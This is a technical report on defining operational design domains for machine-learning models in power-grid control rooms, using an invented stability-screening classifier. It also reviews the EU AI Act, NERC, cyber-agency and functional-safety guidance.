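# Operational design domains for AI in safety-critical energy operations

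## What an operational design domain is and how a power grid is kept secure

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which an AI system, or part of one, is designed to work. For a self-driving car, the conditions might be motorways, daylight and dry weather. For a model that helps run a power grid, they might be a range of total demand, a list of the lines that may be out of service, and a maximum age for its input measurements. The system may well still produce correct output outside its domain, but nobody should rely on it there, because its developers have either not tested it in those conditions or found that it did not work well enough.

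Engineers need such a statement because they argue in advance that a system is safe. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists power grid control as a safety-critical system, along with reactor control and flight control. In many of these industries, the developer writes a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards will work in the environments the developer foresees. Someone has to record those environments because the argument only covers conditions similar to them.

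### From road vehicles to aviation, and part of the way to energy

The term "operational design domain" comes from automated driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defined it in J3016, its standard vocabulary for driving automation. In the June 2018 wording, reproduced in the British standards body BSI's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), it means the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A vocabulary entry for the related standard ISO 14812, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a feature that drives only on fully access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

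Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must operate safely within the conditions that define its domain, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, either by handing control back to a driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. Developers choose the domain, and if they cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within it, they may have to narrow it until their evidence covers it.

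Aviation adopted the idea and widened it. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies it to any "AI/ML constituent", meaning a bounded group of hardware or software that contains at least one trained model together with the conventional parts that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. This report calls the trained model and that surrounding software a "machine-learning component". *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) quotes EASA's definition, which is nearly the SAE definition with "constituent" in place of "driving system". This extends a definition written for vehicles to software that could be part of any system.

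Aircraft engineers had always recorded operating conditions. EASA introduced a new term because the old records were too informal for AI and because conditions written for a whole aircraft lack the detail needed to choose training data for one model inside it. The aircraft system and the component therefore each get their own domain. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, explain that the industry could not simply adopt the automotive standards because its regulators work differently, its assurance requirements are stricter, and any new practice has to fit the existing ones. They think their own concepts are generic enough for other sectors, but they did not test this. EASA's paper did not settle how to define these domains, and developers had no further guidance, so *Formulating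 a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a tabular language for writing them.

The rail industry has also taken up the operational design domain. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written at the train manufacturer Alstom, cites a definition from a 2025 German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, that covers any AI system. Its example is a model that looks for welding defects in photographs. Experts set limits on image brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and displacement of the piece (up to 5 millimetres). The paper also reports that railways still use AI only where safety does not depend on it.

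The energy industry has adopted parts of this practice but rarely uses the term "operational design domain". ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages 90 percent of the electric load in Texas, lists eight barriers to wider use, including data quality, staff training and the work of retuning models as the grid evolves. The list does not mention a written statement of the conditions under which each model is valid. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a domain limit without using the term. It reports plans to move an assistant from the European research project AI4REALNET out of simulation and into real operation, where it should alert the operator "when data limitations prevent full autonomy". In nuclear power, the American Public Power Association quotes a joint paper in which the Canadian, British and American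 regulators find that nuclear-specific AI standards do not yet give sufficient assurance in high-consequence uses. An energy company that wants to write an operational design domain today will mostly have to borrow its method from road transport and aviation.

Borrowing the concept should in one respect be easier for power grids than it was for aircraft. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often use learned models exactly where they cannot write a full specification. Nobody can list every image that a runway camera might record. But a grid model's inputs are mostly named physical quantities, measured in units such as megawatts and kilovolts, and engineers can at least set bounds on them.

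### How a control room keeps the grid secure

A transmission grid carries power at high voltage from generators to cities and large consumers. Its operators sit in a control room and repeat one cycle all day.

The cycle starts with measurements. Instruments at substations send in voltages, power flows and the positions of circuit breakers every few seconds. Some readings arrive late, some are wrong and some never arrive. A program called the state estimator therefore computes the one consistent picture of the grid that fits the readings best. In the usual form it looks for the state *x* (the voltage at every node, in size and phase angle) that minimises

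Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is reading number *i*, hᵢ(x) is the value that reading ought to have if the grid were in state *x*, and σᵢ is the typical error of the instrument. Accurate instruments thus count for more, and a reading that stays far from its computed value points to a faulty meter.

The result is the operating point, meaning the loads, generation, voltages and flows of the grid at one moment. The program also derives the topology, which records how lines, transformers and busbars (substation conductors where several lines meet) are connected. It does this from the breaker positions, so one wrongly reported breaker can make the estimate wrong for the nearby part of the grid. The control room's later calculations start from the operating point and topology, as does any learned model that uses them as input.

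Operators then compare the operating point with the operating limits. Current on each line is limited because too much of it heats the line and makes it sag. Voltage has to stay within a band, and frequency has to stay close to 50 or 60 hertz, depending on the country. Stability limits also apply because generators have to keep turning in step with one another after a disturbance. All these limits apply whether or not the operator uses AI.

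A grid must stay within its limits and also be able to withstand the sudden loss of any one element, such as a line or generator. Engineers call this second requirement N-1, and each possible loss a contingency. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 600 megawatts and each have a limit of 1,000. Both are within their limits, but the grid is insecure because if one line trips and the power has no other route, the other must carry 1,200. The safe total for the pair is therefore 1,000 megawatts, half of their combined limit.

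The control room cannot directly measure whether the grid would withstand a contingency, so it has to calculate this. In a security assessment, it takes each contingency in turn, removes the affected element from a computer model of the grid, and checks what would follow. A load-flow calculation gives the flows and voltages after the grid has settled. Determining whether the generators would stay synchronized during the first seconds is harder and requires a dynamic simulation, which follows the machines through the disturbance in small time steps.

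If a contingency would break a limit, the operators move generation from one power station to another, switch lines or busbars to redirect the flow, adjust transformers or, as a last resort, disconnect customers. Then they run the assessment again. Computing time constrains this process. ERCOT reports that security-constrained optimal power flow, which calculates the best generator settings that would also keep the grid within its limits during the contingencies, takes so long that the company has to limit the scope of its real-time studies.

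### Where learned models sit today

Forecasting is the most established use of AI in grid operations. ERCOT runs learned models that predict how much energy is stored in batteries and how much power large flexible consumers will draw. The models forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and also a day and a week ahead, with hourly updates. The main forecast averages seven models, and a separate neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT evidently treats ordinary and extreme conditions as needing different models, which is a rough domain boundary even if no document calls it that. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes further uses in forecasting renewable output and grid losses and in visually inspecting equipment.

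Using machine learning for security screening is an older idea, but it has seen less operational use. *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (2017) proposed two models. One approximates the load flow very quickly and identifies the contingencies most likely to cause an overload. The other suggests which substation to act at. The scheme still used standard tools to assess security after the machine had chosen an action, and it retrained the models at night or at weekends as the grid changed. Eight years later, ERCOT still listed faster security-constrained calculations as a potential, rather than current, use of machine learning.

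Tools that advise on switching and other remedies have gone somewhat further, but a person always decides. GridOptions has run in a transmission operator's control room. VDE (2026), the German electrical engineering association, describes GridCompanion, a Fraunhofer institute's assistant that helps control-room staff with their analyses and does not intervene in the grid. AINETUS, the open-source project that grew out of AI4REALNET, is at the "sandbox" stage, according to its host, LF Energy. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) covers language-model agents such as GridMind and X-GridAgent, which accept requests in ordinary language and call conventional solvers for the power-flow and contingency calculations.

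IEEE PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection* lists neural networks for detecting high-impedance faults as an emerging application. Such a fault typically occurs when a broken line lies on dry ground, where it may draw too little current for an ordinary relay to detect. Plant control has the least public documentation. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports on an exercise in which regulators and plant licensees worked through a mock safety case for a model that detects anomalies in live reactor data but does not control the plant.

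### The example model

The worked numbers from here on use an invented model, a classifier for a transmission grid with 500 contingencies on its list. Every five minutes it takes the operating point and topology from the state estimator and labels each contingency "stable" or "unstable", according to whether the grid would stay stable after that loss. Its developers trained it on full dynamic simulations of many thousands of operating points. Suppose one simulation takes 30 seconds on one processor. Simulating all 500 contingencies then takes 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours, so finishing within five minutes requires 50 processors in parallel. Covering each of the next 24 hours as well requires 1,250. The model takes less than a second. The control room runs the full simulation for contingencies labelled "unstable", so a false "unstable" only adds some computing time, but it accepts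 "stable" labels without checking them.

### When the grid is safe and when the model is valid

The operating limits determine whether the grid is secure, while the operational design domain determines whether people can trust the model. Both consist of ranges for much the same quantities, but the grid can be secure or insecure regardless of whether the model can be trusted.

On a mild weekday afternoon, all lines are in service and demand is in the middle of the training data's range. The grid is secure, and the model is inside its domain. It outputs "stable" 500 times, with the error rate measured in its tests.

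On a cold evening, the grid imports a lot of power over a few long lines, and losing any of them would throw a group of generators out of step. The grid is insecure, but the model is still inside its domain because the developers included plenty of such evenings in the training data. The company bought the model for cases like this, and it labels 12 contingencies "unstable". Simulations confirm the labels, and the operators cut the imports.

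Then a storm takes out five lines in an hour, in a combination that no training example contains. The grid is now insecure and the model is outside its domain, so its labels are unreliable. This is dangerous, but the staff have reason to doubt the labels because alarms are sounding and they know that conditions are abnormal.

In the remaining case, the grid is secure but the model is outside its domain. For example, on a Sunday in spring, a maintenance crew has split a busbar at a large substation, as planned weeks before. Demand is low, the lines are lightly loaded, and the grid would survive any of the 500 contingencies. Nothing in the control room looks wrong, but the model's training data never included that substation with its busbar split.

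Nothing will look wrong while the grid stays secure. The alarms respond to operating limits, and no value is near one. The labels do not reveal a problem either. On a secure grid the correct label for every contingency is "stable", so a model that output "stable" regardless of its input would score 100 percent. Over that Sunday it would produce 144,000 correct labels (288 rounds of 500), and the staff would if anything come to trust it more. They would not learn otherwise from experience, because contingencies are rare and a label cannot be checked against an outcome if the line never trips. On Monday morning demand rises while the busbar is still split, and the grid gradually becomes insecure, but the model still labels every contingency "stable". Only contingencies labelled "unstable" go to full simulation, so none is simulated, and the first sign of trouble may be an actual fault.

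The Sunday example is invented, but the conditions behind it are ordinary. *Power Grid Behavioral Patterns and Risks of Generalization in Applied Machine Learning* (Li, Drgona and colleagues, 2023) examined operational data from real grids and found that topology, load and generation all vary over time, so a changed topology is a normal event on a grid. The paper warns that models whose designers ignore these patterns can give "infeasible, unrealizable, or completely meaningless predictions on new inputs". This warning is based on methods in the research literature, so it does not show how often deployed tools fail in this way.

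Dario and colleagues make the same distinction for aviation. They describe domain monitoring as concerned with the boundaries of a system's functionality, not with safety conditions. Beyond those boundaries performance may drop "without necessarily leading to a safety issue". They also distinguish it from monitoring the data and monitoring the model's own behaviour. Checks against the operating limits therefore cannot replace a check of the domain. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* recommends grounding an agent's output in solvers, so that it respects limits such as voltage limits and thermal ratings. This works well for a proposed action, because a solver can compute whether the action would overload a line. But when a model outputs only "stable", there is no action to check, and the only way to test that output against the limits is to run the simulation the model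 was meant to avoid.

The distinction also affects how wide the domain has to be. A screening model must be valid on both sides of the security boundary, so its domain, and the data behind it, must include many operating points at which no operator would willingly run the grid. The aviation example can mislead here. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate a domain with the flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and speed for an aircraft. Flying outside the envelope is usually dangerous in itself, so the edge of the domain lies close to the edge of safety. A grid operator who copied that pattern would define the example model's domain as normal, secure operation, and would then have to switch the model off on the cold evening with the heavy imports.

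## Deciding what the AI may do and which rules apply

Before defining operating conditions, the company has to establish what the model is for, what actions may be taken based on its output, and what could happen if that output is wrong. The answers determine how strict the domain must be. A forecast that planners revise every hour can have loosely stated limits, but a model that disconnects a line needs tight limits and far more evidence to support them.

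### Authority and the cost of an error

In advisory use, a person decides whether to act on the model's output. In closed-loop use, the output acts on equipment directly. A company should classify each output separately, because one tool can be advisory for some outputs and effectively closed-loop for others. The example model is advisory when it outputs "unstable". But the control room accepts "stable" labels without checking them, so the output in effect determines the decision, and the company should be as careful with those labels as with closed-loop commands.

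The time before an action takes effect limits what kind of check is possible. An operator needs minutes to question a recommendation, but a protection relay must act within a fraction of a second, too fast for an operator to check it first. It also matters whether anyone can undo the action. An operator who opened a line on bad advice can usually close it again, but a large generator may need hours to restart, and nobody can undo an electrocution.

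The last step is to check whether an independent protection layer backs up the model. Relays and automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when frequency or voltage falls too far, are independent because they use their own measurements. A second program that reads the same state estimator is not, because one wrongly reported breaker can cause errors in both the program and the model.

A company can put rough numbers on all this. For the example model, the expected number of unforeseen losses of stability per year is about

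U × f × m × r

where U is the number of contingencies that would be unstable at a typical moment if nobody acted, f is how many times a year each of those elements trips, m is the share of unstable contingencies that the model labels "stable", and r is the chance that the protection behind it fails to contain the disturbance. Suppose U is 2, f is 0.5 and m is 1 percent. With nothing behind the model (r = 1), the result is 0.01, or one event in a hundred years. With protection that contains nine disturbances out of ten, it is one in a thousand years. A company that wants the second figure without the protection has to get the miss rate down to 0.1 percent.

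The same formula shows how much leaving the domain raises the risk. Suppose the model misses 1 percent of unstable contingencies inside its domain and 50 percent outside, and spends 2 percent of the year outside. Its average miss rate is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50, or just under 2 percent. About a week a year outside the domain therefore nearly doubles the risk. The real risk would probably be higher, because the storms that push a grid out of the domain also trip lines.

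The table shows how these choices apply to four functions. Its entries describe a typical arrangement, and a company that gives a function more authority will need a stricter domain for it.

| Function | Who acts on the output | Time before it takes effect | Can anyone undo it? | What stands behind it | Costly error | Domain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecast | Staff who schedule generation | An hour to a day | Mostly, at a price | Reserve generation and the next forecast | Demand far above the forecast in extreme weather | Loose: weather, season, type of day |
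| Security screening (the example model) | An operator for "unstable", nobody for "stable" | Up to five minutes | Yes, until a fault occurs | Relays and load shedding, which limit the damage | An unstable contingency labelled "stable" | Strict: topology, operating point, age of data |
| Switching advice | An operator, after a load-flow check | Several minutes | Usually, by switching back | The load-flow check and the next security assessment | Advice that passes the check because both use the same wrong topology | Moderate, but strict on topology |
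| Fault detection that trips a line | The relay itself | A fraction of a second to some seconds | The line can return to service, but an injury is permanent | Ordinary relays, which may miss a high-impedance fault | A live broken line left energised, or a healthy line tripped in a storm | Strictest |

What the AI is allowed to do matters more here than the technology it uses. If the fault detector only raised an alarm, a false positive would send a crew out unnecessarily, and a fairly loose domain would be enough. If the same model can trip the line, a false positive may disconnect a healthy line when the grid most needs it, so the domain should be tighter. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) similarly vary their controls by use in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory. They accept more automation for uses such as customer energy reports,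 but think autonomous protection may need a hybrid design with a fallback and manual operation.

The company should write the result down before any data work starts, and a few sentences are enough. The example model may remove a contingency from the simulation queue for one five-minute cycle. It may not change an operating limit, cancel a simulation an operator requested, or send a command to equipment. If a later team wants to extend those permissions, it will know to revisit the domain too.

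### Binding law in the European Union

The main binding law written specifically for AI is the European Union's AI Act. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the provider (the company that develops it or has it developed) intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity, gas or heating supply. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document their systems, and meet requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight.

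These obligations do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for energy supply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment or a gas appliance, they apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the year of full effect.

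A high-risk system already in service before its date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. If the provider intends it for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. Grid models need retraining as the grid changes, so an owner who hopes to rely on the exemption should get legal advice on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

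The 2026 regulation also rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure creates such a danger. The provider has some influence over the first test because it determines the intended purpose, but its description of the component does not change the consequences of a failure. Systems that serve only non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience or performance do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

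It is less clear how this applies to a control room. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) appeared in May, before the new definition took effect. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), describes a category limited to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and are used by a "critical entity", a status that governments assign to companies under a separate directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one utility and exempt at another. A utility does not have to tell its vendor whether it is a critical entity, but it can require compliance in its procurement documents.

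The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples for electricity, some of which are difficult to reconcile. The Commission classes anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not when an operator checks its results. In most control rooms these would be the same tool. Demand forecasting is exempt, as is a system that warns the control centre of an impending outage. The Commission reasons that such a warning is only one precaution among several, and that a wrong warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning covers false alarms but not missed warnings, which are the dangerous error once operators have come to rely on the system.

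The Commission also exempts a system that forecasts grid imbalances, on the grounds that it has no direct link to harm, but accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and therefore the electricity supply. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the rule that a system qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety.

On this reading, the example model is probably high-risk if a critical entity uses it, because its "stable" labels replace a simulation and so make it more than one precaution among several. If the company simulated all 500 contingencies anyway and used the same code only to decide which to simulate first, the model would look much more like the exempt warning system, so the decision about authority can change a model's legal category.

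### North American rules

The United States has no equivalent for the electricity sector. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI there in September 2025, and they expect standards to lag behind adoption. General reliability rules still apply. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada, requires transmission operators to assess the security of their system in real time at least once every 30 minutes. Its TOP-010 standard also requires a procedure for judging the quality of that analysis and showing the operator the result.

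Neither standard was written with machine learning in mind. Still, a company that uses a model in the assessment would struggle to judge the quality of the analysis without knowing the conditions under which the model is valid. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations includes advice on human factors but creates no obligations.

### What nine cyber agencies advise

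The most detailed advice on AI in industrial control comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. "Operational technology" means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to ask first whether an established tool would do the job. They also recommend limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

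The agencies list ten risks. The right-hand column below, added for this report, describes what a written domain could contribute in each case.

| Risk | What may go wrong, according to the agencies | What a written domain could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Attackers manipulate data, models or software and get past safety measures | Little, since false inputs can stay within every stated range |
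| Data quality | Good sensor data is hard to collect from scattered sites | A minimum quality and a maximum age for inputs |
| Model drift | New data stops resembling the training data | A baseline for noticing the change |
| Lack of explainability | Staff cannot diagnose errors or audit decisions | Little |
| Operator workload | False alarms distract staff or cause needless shutdowns | Some help in deciding which alarms deserve trust |
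| Regulatory compliance | A company cannot produce the audit trail that a regulator wants | A record to audit against |
| Dependency | Staff miss what the AI misses and lose manual skills | A list of conditions in which they must work without it |
| Interoperability | Protocols and data formats do not match | Little |
| Complexity | The whole system becomes harder to troubleshoot | Nothing, and checking the domain adds software |
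| Reliability | AI is not dependable enough for critical decisions and may invent information | A limit on where anyone may claim reliability |

The last row contains the agencies' firmest position. They write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. By safety they mean protection from physical harm. Their main reason is that a language model can produce a plausible but false answer. Having a person make the decision does not remove this concern, because the agencies also count false information given to human decision-makers as a danger. They add that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, and that how a model reached its answer is hard to audit. In their description of a typical company, predictive models work close to the equipment, and language models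 stay in the business network, perhaps using exported data.

Another reason is that a domain is hard to define for free text, which has no ranges comparable to the bounds engineers can set on a grid model's inputs. An agent that turns an operator's request into a load-flow study is easier to defend if the solver computes the result and the operator can see which study it ran, because the decision then rests on the study. If the operator reads only the agent's summary of the results, the agencies' objection applies in full.

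### Functional-safety documents and the nuclear regulators

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as emergency shutdown systems. Its established standards rely on engineers being able to specify and inspect a system's logic, which they mostly cannot do with a trained model. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, therefore classifies AI by its role and its technology. The role ranges from making a safety decision automatically to being so well separated that the AI cannot affect safety. The technology falls into one of three classes, depending on whether engineers can meet the existing standards with it, could meet them with additional measures, or know of no way to meet them.

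The example model would not fit neatly into this scheme. It is not part of the relays that carry out the safety function, but its errors determine how often the grid depends on those relays.

A technical report contains no requirements. ISO and IEC planned the TS 22440 series to supply them, along with guidance and worked examples. But a technical specification binds a company only if a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it. A utility could refer to the series in its purchase contracts without waiting for a regulator.

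The joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators is also advisory. It grades AI uses by the consequences of a failure and by how autonomously the system acts, much as the table of four functions does. The regulators found a gap in nuclear AI standards, so a plant operator cannot simply cite a standard and has to justify its use of AI in its own safety case.

### Which documents ask for a written domain

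None of these documents requires an operational design domain by that name. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires a provider to state the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines to include "the specific context and conditions of use". That statement is in substance a written operational design domain, although a provider might try to satisfy the requirement with a paragraph too vague for software to check.

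The guidance from CISA and its partner cyber agencies implies an operational design domain. The agencies call it vital to understand the states in which a system can fail to give accurate results, and they want thresholds for going back to conventional systems. Their worked example, a fictional tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, limits network use to 80 percent of bandwidth and aims to cut downtime by 25 percent. But it omits the domain, giving no range of load or temperature and no type of generator for which the predictions should hold.

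NERC's standard on the quality of analysis also implies a domain, as does the nuclear regulators' paper, through the safety case. ISO/IEC TR 5469 at most implies one, because engineers can show that a model is dependable only under stated conditions. NERC's 30-minute rule does not address a domain, and neither do the Commission's electricity examples, which concern only the legal category. A company that wants a domain precise enough to test will have to require one itself.

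### Fixed lines around permitted uses

The agencies' position on language models rules out a use in advance, whatever the evidence for a particular product. A fixed rule like this is easy to apply. Smaller utilities can refuse a whole category of products even though, as Stewart and colleagues point out, they cannot experiment with many of them and often lack the bargaining power to have one changed.

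Fixed limits also make it harder to extend the AI's authority gradually. After a quiet spring in which the screening model has correctly labeled cases "stable", someone will propose letting it do more. A limit that doesn't change with experience is useful here because such a record can be misleading.

One argument against bans is that people tend to draw the lines in the wrong places. A ban on one technology still allows a badly tested classifier built with another, and it may outlast the weaknesses that justified it. A ban on a type of use is hard to define, since nearly the same anomaly detector falls on both sides of the line in the Commission's examples. Refusing a tool also has a downside, because computing time already limits real-time studies at ERCOT. For a contingency that would otherwise get no study, a model that catches 99 percent of unstable cases is a large improvement, as long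 as nobody uses its "stable" label to skip a check they would otherwise have done.

The arguments against a prohibition are strongest when it is defined by the technology or the name of the application, and much weaker when it is defined by the consequence. A defensible rule would forbid a model to take or approve any irreversible action unless an independent protection layer backs it up. Permission for other actions would depend on the domain and the test evidence. This rule would allow the example model only while the relays and load shedding are working, so their availability should be a condition for using it.

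## Writing the domain: parameters, ranges and the relations between them

Once the company has decided what the model may do, it can write down the conditions in which the model may do it. The written domain lists parameters, the values each may take, and the relations that must hold between the parameters. Software will check it every five minutes, so each line has to refer to something the control room measures or computes. In *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people who work on automated driving and reported, among other problems, that nobody can say exactly what "in good weather conditions" means. A phrase like "normal system conditions" would be just as hard to define in a control room.

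### Which parameters to list

Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters of an aircraft system into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the product, such as air temperature. Operational parameters describe the product's state, such as altitude and speed. System health parameters specify whether the system has to work only when nothing has failed, or also with a failed sensor or a damaged part. The boundary of an aircraft is obvious, but a grid company has to choose where its system ends. The simplest choice is to count its own network and control room as the system and everything else as environment.

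| Group | Parameters for a grid | How they can make a model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Temperature, wind, sunshine, ice, dryness of the ground; season, type of day | Consumption and equipment behave differently than in the training data |
| Operation | Total load and its split between regions; share of wind and solar; inertia; voltages; flows on the main lines; topology | The grid responds to a fault in a way the training data does not contain |
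| System health | Age and completeness of measurements; whether the state estimator has converged; failed meters or data links | The input no longer describes the real grid |

Engineers tend to forget the last group. Most of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed thought the SAE definition was incomplete, and a major omission they named was the vehicle's internal state, including what its sensors can do. On a grid, this group includes the state estimator. It starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly until further corrections make almost no difference, which is called convergence. If it fails to converge, its output may not correspond to any possible state of the grid, even though each number looks reasonable.

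A parameter needs to be in the domain only if it can affect whether the model's output is correct. The example model assesses stability from the electrical state of the grid. A thunderstorm that has not yet changed the load or tripped a line makes faults more likely, but it does not change which contingencies the grid would survive, so this model's domain can leave out the weather. The domain of a detector for broken lines lying on the ground has to include the weather, because the current it has to detect depends on how dry the ground is.

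Each parameter also needs a definition. EirGrid and SONI's *Weekly Operational Constraints Update* (2026), from the transmission operators of Ireland and Northern Ireland, limits non-synchronous generation plus net imports to 75 percent of demand plus net exports. Non-synchronous sources, such as wind and solar farms, have no heavy machine turning in step with the grid. Since May 2025 the operators have been trying out a revised calculation that includes small solar installations and treats batteries and undersea cables differently. If a model's developers had used the old calculation and its domain check used the new one, the same 75 percent limit would permit different operating points.

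### Why ranges are not enough

A list of parameter ranges includes every combination of the permitted values. Some of those combinations never occur, and the developers may have no evidence for others. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of a domain, and the relations between them its ontology. They think that many ranges are evident but that some relations are almost impossible to define in advance, for instance those that depend on the weather.

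Grid engineers have long written such relations. To prevent a voltage collapse, one unit in the northwest of Northern Ireland must run when demand there reaches 1,550 megawatts and wind output is below 450 megawatts. If a certain gas turbine is also available, the demand threshold rises to 1,608 megawatts. Separate ranges for demand and wind could not express this rule, because the unit is required only when high demand and low wind coincide. Another rule requires two large generators near Dublin when Irish demand exceeds 4,000 megawatts and three when it exceeds 4,700, assuming that an undersea cable to Britain is working.

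These rules are operating limits, but the same document also gives the conditions behind its studies, which come close to an operational design domain. The engineers normally study peak demand. They do not test wind output in Ireland above 2,000 megawatts, because the limits on other power stations usually matter less above that level. The long-term limits hold for an intact network. If an outage changes the assumptions of the weekly studies, EirGrid and SONI try to publish new results on the next working day.

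Other relations hold only most of the time. Summer days are usually warmer than winter days, but not always, so a strict rule cannot express the relation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) therefore adds probabilities. The engineer states how often each value of a parameter occurs and describes dependencies as functions, for example temperature as a function of season with some random variation. An algorithm then computes how often each combination should occur. The usual alternative, a table of conditional probabilities for every dependency, is unmanageable for a large domain. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic trains.

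The frequency of each condition matters because the average error rate depends on it. In Wiesbrock's illustration, a classifier recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 percent on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 percent if those numbers are reversed. Similarly, a permitted wind and solar share of 0 to 60 percent does not specify whether 55 percent occurs on one night a year or on a hundred. A grid company can usually take the frequencies from its own records, although these describe the grid as it was in the past.

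### The example model's domain in full

| Condition | Permitted values | Where the software gets the value |
|---|---|---|
| Total load | 8 to 14 gigawatts | State estimator |
| Wind and solar share | 0 to 60 percent of load | State estimator |
| Topology | At most two of 40 listed lines out of service, and everything else in its normal arrangement | Breaker positions |
| Age of measurements | Under 60 seconds for every reading | Time stamps |
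| State estimator | Converged in the current five-minute cycle | Status signal |
| Relation between load and share | Load × (1 − share) of at least 4 gigawatts | Calculated from the first two rows |

All six conditions have to hold at once, and a missing value counts as a failure.

The last row relates load to the share of wind and solar. This invented grid has no direct-current cables and few batteries, so load × (1 − share) is roughly the power that comes from machines turning in step with the grid. The stored energy of these machines, called inertia, slows any change in frequency. Below 4 gigawatts, so few of them are running that frequency changes very fast after a loss, and the developers did not trust their simulations there. The relation allows the full 60 percent of wind and solar at a load of 10 gigawatts or more, but only 50 percent at 8 gigawatts. A company that calculates inertia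 continuously can instead set a minimum for inertia itself, as EirGrid and SONI do at 28,000 megawatt-seconds.

On a chart of load against share, the relation removes less than 3 percent of the box. But the grid operates in the removed corner on windy nights and sunny spring Sundays, so the relation could exclude much more than 3 percent of the year. Before accepting such a relation, the company should use its own records to count the hours that would be excluded.

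The topology row permits one arrangement with all 40 lines in service, 40 with one line out, and 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 with two out, for a total of 821 topologies. Allowing a third line out would add 9,880 more, making the total about 13 times as large, so this row strongly affects how many tests the developers will need. Some of the 780 pairs may cut off a substation entirely, and the company may want to exclude those by name.

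The words "everything else in its normal arrangement" are easy to leave out. Without them, the Sunday with the split busbar would meet every condition in the table, because the load is low, no listed line is out, and the measurements are fresh.

### Domains for the system, the component and the model

The table combines conditions on the trained model with conditions on the machine-learning component, which includes the model and the software around it. Load, share and topology belong to the model's own domain, while the age of the measurements and the convergence of the estimator belong only to the component's domain. The numbers the model receives do not show how old they are, so a check written for the model alone would accept measurements that were ten minutes old.

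Kaakai and colleagues give each layer of a design its own domain. The top layer here is the control room's security assessment, which has to work in all conditions that can occur on the grid, including a load of 15 gigawatts or the loss of five lines in a storm. The company assigns part of those conditions to the component, and the component's designers assign part of the component's share to the model. EASA has since issued a proposed third version of its concept paper for comment, so the aviation guidance this scheme builds on may still change.

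One worked example is a component used during take-off. It should function from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above, at up to 0.4 times the speed of sound. Its developers had too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restricted the component's model to sea level and above. The component may still receive inputs from airports below sea level, so its other software has to recognise these and handle them another way.

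A component can also contain several models, each with its own domain. A company might train one stability model for winter and another for summer, much as ERCOT uses a separate network for some extreme weather. Sometimes it makes sense to give a model a wider domain than the component needs. If the developers of the example model train and test it on loads from 7.5 to 14.5 gigawatts, a load of 13.9 gigawatts will not be at the edge of the data.

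### Six categories of data

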